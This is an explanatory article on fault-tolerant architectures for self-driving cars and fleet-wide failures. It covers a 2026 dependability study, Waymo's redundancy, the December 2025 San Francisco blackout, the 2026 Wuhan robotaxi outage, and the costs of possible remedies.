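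Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, compared four designs for a level 4 highway pilot, which drives on highways with no person ready to take over. They calculated how long each design would keep running as its parts failed, and how often it would end in a safe stop or an unsafe state.

### One unsafe trajectory in four designs

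A fault could make the car's main driving software plan a lane change into a truck alongside. In all four designs, two identical simple units select which plan reaches the steering, brakes and motor. If no plan is acceptable, the car carries out a previously stored emergency stop.

Triple modular redundancy has three complete driving channels with different software, and the two simple units act as voters. Even healthy channels may therefore plan different trajectories, so the voters look for a majority of similar ones. If two channels are healthy, they outvote the faulty channel's lane change. If one of the healthy channels has gone silent, the other disagrees with the faulty channel, and the car makes the stored stop. If both have gone silent, the voters accept the only plan they receive, and the car steers into the truck. The car also carries out an unsafe maneuver if two faulty channels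 both plan it.

The channel-wise doer/checker/fallback design has one system that drives, one that continuously plans a minimal risk maneuver, and a monitor that checks both plans against its own model of the surroundings. The monitor rejects the lane change, and the car follows the fallback plan if the monitor has approved it. If the monitor is also faulty and approves the lane change, the car carries it out. If the monitor stops sending output, the car makes the stored stop, even when the driving system is healthy.

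The layer-wise doer/checker/fallback design gives the main system and the backup their own monitors. The main monitor rejects the lane change, and the backup stops the car using a plan that its own monitor has checked. The backup also takes over if the main monitor stops responding. As in the channel-wise design, the car makes the lane change if the main monitor wrongly approves it.

AD-EYE has a main channel that drives and a second channel with two separate components. One uses simplified perception to set limits on what the main channel may do, and the other plans a stop. The lane change breaks the limits, so the car switches to the stopping plan. Nothing checks that plan, so a fault in it could still cause a collision. If a fault has made the limits too loose, the car carries out the lane change.

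### The model's assumptions

Drago and colleagues assume that each complex part, such as a driving channel or a monitor, fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that the simple units fail a tenth as often. In the baseline case, 87.5% of the complex parts' failures are independent, and the rest can disable several parts at once. A failed complex part produces wrong outputs 30% of the time and otherwise produces none. The stored emergency stop is assumed to succeed 85% of the time.

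In the voting design, healthy channels with different software can disagree so much that there is no majority. The study adds a parameter for how often this happens and tries three values, once in 10,000 hours (high), once in 100,000 hours (medium) and once in a million hours (low).

Unlike the monitor in a Simplex system, which has to be simple enough to verify, the monitors here are complex parts that fail as often as the systems they check, and a shared cause can disable both.

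### Three rankings

The study followed each design for 5,000 to 35,000 operating hours. It also calculated the outcome if every car ran until it stopped permanently or reached an unsafe state.

| Measure | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Avoiding an unsafe state over the periods studied | Layer-wise; channel-wise; voting with low disagreement; AD-EYE; voting with medium disagreement; voting with high disagreement |
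| Average time in operation | Voting with low or medium disagreement; layer-wise; AD-EYE and channel-wise; voting with high disagreement |
| Chance of eventually ending in a safe stop | AD-EYE; channel-wise; the voting and layer-wise designs |

The layer-wise design leads the first ranking but not the last because the first is based on how many cars have reached an unsafe state so far, and the last on what share of all endings are unsafe. In an invented example, 60 of 100 cars with a cautious design have stopped for good within the period, six of them unsafely. Of 100 cars with a design that keeps driving, only 30 have ended their service, five of them unsafely. The design that keeps driving has had fewer unsafe endings at that point, but if the proportions stay the same until every car has ended its service, it will have about 17 and the cautious design 10.

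The safety ranking depends largely on the stored stop, which fails 15% of the time. The table below uses the study's rates to estimate how often a single event leads directly to a failed stored stop while everything else still works. It excludes shared failures and combinations of failures.

| Design | Event that triggers the stored stop | Failed stored stops per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | None | 0 |
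| Channel-wise | The monitor goes silent | 0.92 |
| AD-EYE | The component that sets the limits goes silent | 0.92 |
| Voting, low disagreement | Healthy channels disagree | 0.15 |
| Voting, medium disagreement | Healthy channels disagree | 1.5 |
| Voting, high disagreement | Healthy channels disagree | 15 |

By this estimate, voting with low disagreement should be safer than the channel-wise design, and in the study it is at first. Over longer periods it is less safe because it keeps driving with failed channels. AD-EYE probably does worse than the channel-wise design because nothing checks its stopping plan.

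### Driving on after a first failure

If the backup layer fails in the layer-wise design, the main layer can keep driving. The passengers reach their destination and the car doesn't stop in traffic, but it no longer has a backup. If the main system then fails, the car can only perform the stored stop, and it may not manage that if the main monitor is also faulty. The voting design also keeps driving, but after two channels have gone silent, nothing checks the third.

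The added risk depends mainly on how long the car drives in this condition. At the study's failure rate, a given complex part has a 1.7 in a million chance of failing in the next ten minutes, which may be long enough to leave the highway. Over 1,000 hours, the chance is about 1%.

When the channel-wise design and AD-EYE detect that the backup has failed, they use the main system to stop the car. This shortens the time the car is exposed to a second failure but ends many more trips. The study's measures somewhat favor this approach, because the model counts a completed controlled stop as safe even in a live lane.

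When Drago and colleagues raised the share of failures that produce wrong outputs from 10% to 50%, unsafe endings became more common in the layer-wise design and, to a lesser extent, in the voting design. The rate of unsafe endings barely changed in the channel-wise design and AD-EYE, which try to stop after the first failure. Those two designs depend more on the stored stop, so varying its success rate between 75% and 95% affected them most.

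More wrong outputs also made the channel-wise design and AD-EYE run longer on average. A silent monitor triggers the stored stop immediately, whereas one that gives wrong outputs may lead to a controlled stop that takes a little longer. In AD-EYE, a faulty stopping component can also go unnoticed while the main channel keeps driving. This extra running time is undesirable because the car is driving with a broken backup.

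### Why shared failures lengthen the average operating time

In all the designs, the mean time to failure rose as more failures had a shared cause. This follows largely from how the study sets the failure rates, though it seems to contradict the usual advice to avoid common-mode failures.

Let λ be the total failure rate of each complex part and p the share of its failures that are independent. Independent failures then occur at a rate of pλ in each part, and shared failures occur at a rate of (1 − p)λ for the whole group. With three complex parts, the rate of separate failure events is

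3pλ + (1 − p)λ = (1 + 2p)λ

Because λ is fixed, raising the shared portion makes the parts fail together more often and separately less often. A shared failure that disables three parts counts as one event instead of three. If p falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the average time to the first event rises from about 34,500 to 38,500 hours, so a design that stops after any failure runs longer. The effect was small for voting with medium disagreement and almost absent with high disagreement, where disagreements between healthy channels end many trips.

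A system with a longer average life can still be more likely to fail on a given day. Take a voting system that needs two of its three channels, each with the study's failure rate. It lasts about 83,000 hours on average if all failures are independent and 100,000 hours if all are shared. But over a ten-hour day, the chance of losing the system is about 3 in 100 million with independent failures and 1 in 10,000 with shared ones, more than 3,000 times as high. The average is longer with shared failures because it includes the distant future, when an unrepaired car with independent failures would have lost two channels.

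The study also found that varying the shared portion hardly changed the split between safe and unsafe endings. This is weak evidence that shared failures are harmless, because the study varied that portion only up to 20% and assumed that shared causes never affect the simple units. It also assumed that the stored stop has the same chance of success whatever triggers it, but in a real car, one electrical fault could disable the main system, the monitor and the equipment needed for the stop.

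### Limits of the comparison

The parameters are preliminary estimates, partly based on guidelines from an industry working group, and nobody has checked the results against real vehicles. Drago and colleagues present the results as a comparison of designs, not a prediction. The rates are also far above the limit of about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour that Stefan Poledna, TTTech Auto's technology chief, suggests in the company's *Safety first*. In the channel-wise design, a silent monitor alone would cause failed emergency stops at about 90 times that rate.

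The ranking may also depend on the assumption that every complex part fails at the same rate. A monitor that only checks plans may be simpler than a system that has to drive, and so fail less often. If the monitor in the channel-wise design failed a tenth as often, the rate of failed stored stops in the table above would drop from 0.92 to about 0.09 per million hours, below that of voting with low disagreement. The researchers had no data to justify different rates. They report that the ranking is stable when all the rates change together, but this mostly raises or lowers the failure rates of every design and doesn't test unequal rates.

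In the model, only the voting design has to handle disagreement between healthy parts. In practice, a healthy monitor can also reject a safe plan or miss a dangerous one, as the detectors in earlier sections did. The model includes such errors only after the monitor has failed, which probably makes the three designs with monitors look better than they are.

The model also excludes repairs. The shortest period in the study is 5,000 hours, which a robotaxi driving 15 hours a day reaches after about 11 months. A real operator would normally fix a failed backup long before then, which would mainly help the designs that keep driving. If mechanics restored every car to full working order after each ending, the best measure would be the share of unsafe endings divided by the mean time to failure. By this measure, a design that runs twice as long could have twice the share of unsafe endings and still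 be equally safe per hour.

The model also leaves out delays in detecting faults and the choice of hardware. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (Julitz, 2022) found that designs with a single control unit are more reliable, while designs with several units are more robust against dependent failures because the units can differ more.

Two of the study's five authors, Moritz Antlanger and Sascha Drenkelforth, work for TTTech Auto, a supplier in this market. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that TTTech and the chipmaker Infineon presented a system in which a fallback computer takes over from the main one within milliseconds. TTTech Auto also started The Autonomous, the industry network whose working group selected the four designs and agreed on the parameter guidelines. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving*,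 the working group had already rated doer/checker/fallback designs as the most suitable.

This is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, especially those that favor monitors. But the results don't all favor the supplier's approach, since voting runs longest and AD-EYE most often ends in a safe stop. The researchers have also published their models, so others can repeat the calculations with different rates.

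### What developers document about their vehicles

Waymo has published more about its backups than most developers, and its designs have changed. Waymo (2016) described a secondary computer dedicated to monitoring the main one and intervening if necessary. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the current computer to "two independent engines." Both halves normally run full workloads in parallel, and if one has a fault, the other takes over.

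A backup that can run the full driving software might let the car finish its trip, whereas the older kind could only stop the car. Waymo doesn't say whether the new system finishes the trip or just stops the car. It also doesn't give failure rates or a switchover time, or say whether the two halves use different hardware or software.

Fox News reports that a 2026 recall covered the software of 3,871 Waymo vehicles after some had driven into closed construction zones on freeways. The computers had not broken down, so a second computer running the same software would probably have made the same mistake.

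Waymo also guards against bad plans with a separate AI-based layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end AI systems adds risk because even the best models still hallucinate.

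This layer is the checker in a doer/checker design, but it may not be fully independent of the doer. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the company's foundation model, the large model behind its driving software, generates both trajectories and signals for validating them. If the checker in the car relies on those signals, one error could affect both the plan and the check.

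The table compares what Waymo documents with details that would help assess its design. The entries on collision avoidance, steering, braking and inertial units come from Waymo's website, which mainly describes its older Jaguar vehicles.

| Function | What Waymo documents | Details not given there |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Two halves run in parallel, and either can take over | How similar they are, how fast they switch, and whether the trip continues |
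| Checking plans | A separate AI-based layer checks every trajectory | Which computer it runs on, and what the car does after a rejection |
| Avoiding collisions | Independent systems can slow or stop the car if the main one doesn't respond | Which sensors and software they share with the main system |
| Steering | A second motor with its own controllers and power supply | How much steering force remains after a failure |
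| Braking | A full secondary system can stop the car | How often both systems fail together |
| Measuring motion | Two inertial units check each other, and either can take over | How the car determines which unit is wrong when they disagree |

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, uses a separate fallback computer. Aurora says this computer should keep driving until the truck reaches a safe position, rather than stop immediately. The supplier Continental (2024) is developing the fallback system and expected production to start in 2027. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International calls the arrangement a "dual engineering approach." Having another company develop the fallback should add some design diversity.

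BMW's earlier design also used two channels that could each drive the car. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes the design's normal mode and three fallback modes. Formal verification can show that such a system switches modes correctly under the modeled faults, but not how often those faults will occur.

None of these production designs exactly matches any of the study's four architectures. Waymo's combines parallel computers with a checker and separate collision avoidance. Outsiders cannot calculate its safety from the published descriptions. The calculation would require each part's failure rate, the share of failures with a common cause, the share that produce wrong outputs, and the success rate of emergency stops.

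Waymo probably has the records to estimate some of these numbers. If its cars averaged 20 miles per hour, their 200 million driverless miles took 10 million hours. At the study's rates, a design with three complex parts would have about 275 failure events in that time, enough to usefully estimate how often parts fail and how often they fail together. Regulators could ask for these figures without requiring Waymo to publish its software.

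## When a whole fleet depends on the same network or remote staff

A single car's failure rate doesn't show how many cars will stop at once. Suppose each of 800 robotaxis in a city stops in its lane for ten minutes once every 1,000 hours. If the stops are independent, at least one car is stopped about an eighth of the time, and three at once are very rare. If every stop has the same cause, the streets stay clear for 1,000 hours and then all 800 cars stop together. Each car is equally reliable in both cases, so testing cars individually can't reveal which case applies.

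Cars in one fleet run the same software and rely on the same maps, mobile networks, cloud services and remote staff. A problem with any of these can affect the whole fleet at once, which is called a common-mode failure. A second computer in each car doesn't protect against a network outage if both computers need that network. Stopping is a reasonable fallback only while other traffic can get around the car and somebody is free to help it. When hundreds of cars stop at once, they may block traffic and the remote staff may all be busy.

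### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

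The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company reports no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help to proceed. This count overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Some later accounts, including a hearing summary by SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, misreported the stops as more than 1,500 cars, but some of the 829 cars stopped more than once. In over 96% of the stops, the car then drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars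 62 times, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and seven of the reports mention Waymo cars blocking public transit. The agency believes its records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. It also finds it hard to separate the cars' effect from the blackout's.

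Firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests, and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. The backlog may therefore not explain every blocked street. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. The suspension prevented new trips but did not free cars already stuck, and Waymo let passengers finish trips in progress, as a company manager explained at a city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco.

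The blackout also overloaded Waymo's telephone lines. Emergency dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes a passenger who gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked home. According to SFMTA, dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline in June 2025 without getting an effective response.

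Even when remote staff answer, they can do little to clear a road. Waymo told Congress that its assistants don't drive the cars. In rare cases, some US staff could move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but had done this only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost mobile coverage (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, instead called the event an "operational management failure" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Waymo's later account of the backlog supports his view, though some cars may also have had connection problems.

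### How requests pile up

Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every five minutes, for a total of 160 requests a minute. Forty remote assistants who take 30 seconds per request can answer 80 a minute, so the backlog at first grows by 80 requests a minute.

The growth slows because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. If the five minutes between a car's requests count only driving time, about 250 cars are waiting after five minutes and about 350 after ten. The number levels off at 400, when the 400 cars still driving send 80 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. Half the fleet is then standing still, and each car that sends a request waits five minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give.

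The same staff would have seemed more than enough the day before. If each car normally asks for help once every 40 minutes, the 40 assistants are busy only a quarter of the time. A backlog builds quickly once the cars ask more often than every ten minutes. These rates are invented, but one assistant for every 20 cars is generous. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

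Stopped cars can also block one another. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* points out, based on images from the blackout, that some cars may have to move before others can. Assistants who answer requests in order of arrival may clear a car to move while another waiting car still blocks it. By the time the road ahead is free, the intersection may have changed, and the car has to request help again. If half the answers are wasted this way, the assistants free only 40 cars a minute, and the number waiting levels off at 600 instead of 400.

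Smith says that inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests are a problem across the industry, and that they can make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage would cause. A better system would first answer the car at the front of a line or the one blocking an ambulance, which requires the operator to track which cars are blocking others.

### Waymo's changes and the loss of a human check

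Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out. Cars in such a region no longer need to send a request before crossing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). According to SFCTA, Waymo has also created a triage system for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training. A 2024 California law gave operators until July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

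Marking the region is probably the most effective of these changes, because it reduces the number of requests. In the queue example, cutting requests by four-fifths would leave 32 a minute, well within what 40 assistants can answer.

However, it also removes a human check when intersections are most confusing, with pedestrians crossing in all directions and police officers directing traffic by hand. How much this matters depends on how often assistants told a car not to cross. If they did so once in 1,000 requests, and cars had asked at all 7,000 dark signals, the check would have prevented seven bad crossings. If they never did, the check only delayed the cars. Waymo describes the confirmations as a precaution from its early deployment, which suggests it now considers them less necessary. The rate of refusals would be better evidence of whether they are.

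### The Wuhan outage of March 2026

On March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). In their official statement, police blamed a suspected system failure, reported no injuries and left the underlying cause to further investigation.

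In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road, so that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The doors worked, but the passenger stayed inside because of the heavy traffic nearby. Wang also mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

Many reports say that the cars stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud service. An automated message in the passenger's car gave a "network issue" as the cause, and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considered a communication breakdown more likely than a fault in the driving software. The passenger's car also left the main roadway once its emergency call system responded, which suggests that it could still drive and had been waiting for contact. But analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi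 glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought a flaw in the system's algorithms was also possible.

No official finding has settled the question. The July ifeng column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) treats the lost cloud connection as established fact, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published a cause or a list of fixes by early September.

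The right remedy depends on why the cars stopped. If they lost their connection, a second network might have kept them moving, or they could have used their own sensors to reach the roadside. If a faulty update or a wrong command from a server stopped them, a second network would not have helped, because it would have delivered the same update or command.

### The pause in Chinese permits

In April 2026, China stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, according to unnamed people cited in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan was also suspended, but its rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. Reuters could not immediately verify the pause, but reported that the authorities had ordered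 local governments to carry out inspections.

China gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to a second Bloomberg report, published in The Star as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Momenta received one of the first and announced on July 21 that it could test in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). In August, Apollo Go customers could again book rides in some outlying parts of Wuhan. By late October, the carmaker Xpeng had permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

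The pause limited fleet growth while regulators reviewed the fleets. Other operators may have learned more about the outage during the review, but no cause has been published, so outside engineers can't check whether the industry has fixed the problem.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made on board | A lost connection or overloaded staff | No human check; more software to develop and test; one mistake affects every car |
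| Limits on simultaneous requests | A growing backlog | Fewer rides during an emergency; space to park the cars |
| Staged software releases | A faulty update | Safety fixes reach most cars later; several versions to maintain |
| Independent networks | The failure of one network | Extra equipment and fees for every car |
| Tests of simultaneous failure | Problems that appear only with many cars | Staff time and closed roads; the tests may omit the real emergency |

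Only on-board decisions work when both the network and the staff are unavailable. According to the ifeng column, the June 2026 draft of China's mandatory safety standard requires the car to handle the situation itself if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. It doesn't have to finish the trip, since leaving the traffic lane may be enough. A compromise is to have the car contact remote staff first and proceed alone if no answer comes within, say, 30 seconds. This keeps the human check on ordinary days, but the car must still be able to cross safely without it.

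A limit on requests keeps the human check but takes cars off the road. In the queue example, the staff can support 400 cars, so the operator would have to park the other 400 away from traffic. Passengers would lose rides when they may have few alternatives, as San Francisco's trains and light rail also cut back service during the blackout. The operator must also act quickly, because about 350 cars in the example are waiting after ten minutes. Waymo's suspension came nearly an hour after requests surged.

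In a staged release, an operator gives new software to a few cars first. Suppose 10 cars out of 1,000 receive an update with a fault that stops a car once every 1,000 driving hours on average. If each car drives 15 hours a day, the operator needs 20 days for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. A staged release also can't reveal a problem that occurs only when many cars have the update. Ten cars requesting confirmation at dark signals would never have overloaded Waymo's staff, and Waymo says its method had worked in smaller outages.

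Connecting each car to two mobile networks helps less if both networks rely on the same cables or power supply. If each network is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down for about half a minute a year. If a tenth of each network's downtime has a shared cause, as in the beta-factor model, both are down for about 53 minutes a year, perhaps all during one blackout. A satellite link would share fewer causes of failure with a mobile network but costs more. Backup connections would not have shortened the queue for Waymo's assistants.

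Koopman has proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. SFMTA wants California to require emergency plans and joint exercises that become more demanding as fleets grow, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University has called for regulation of how operators use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An operator can test its staff and phone lines fairly cheaply by sending them hundreds of simulated requests and calls. Testing the cars costs more because the operator has to disconnect many of them at once on closed roads, close enough together to block one another.
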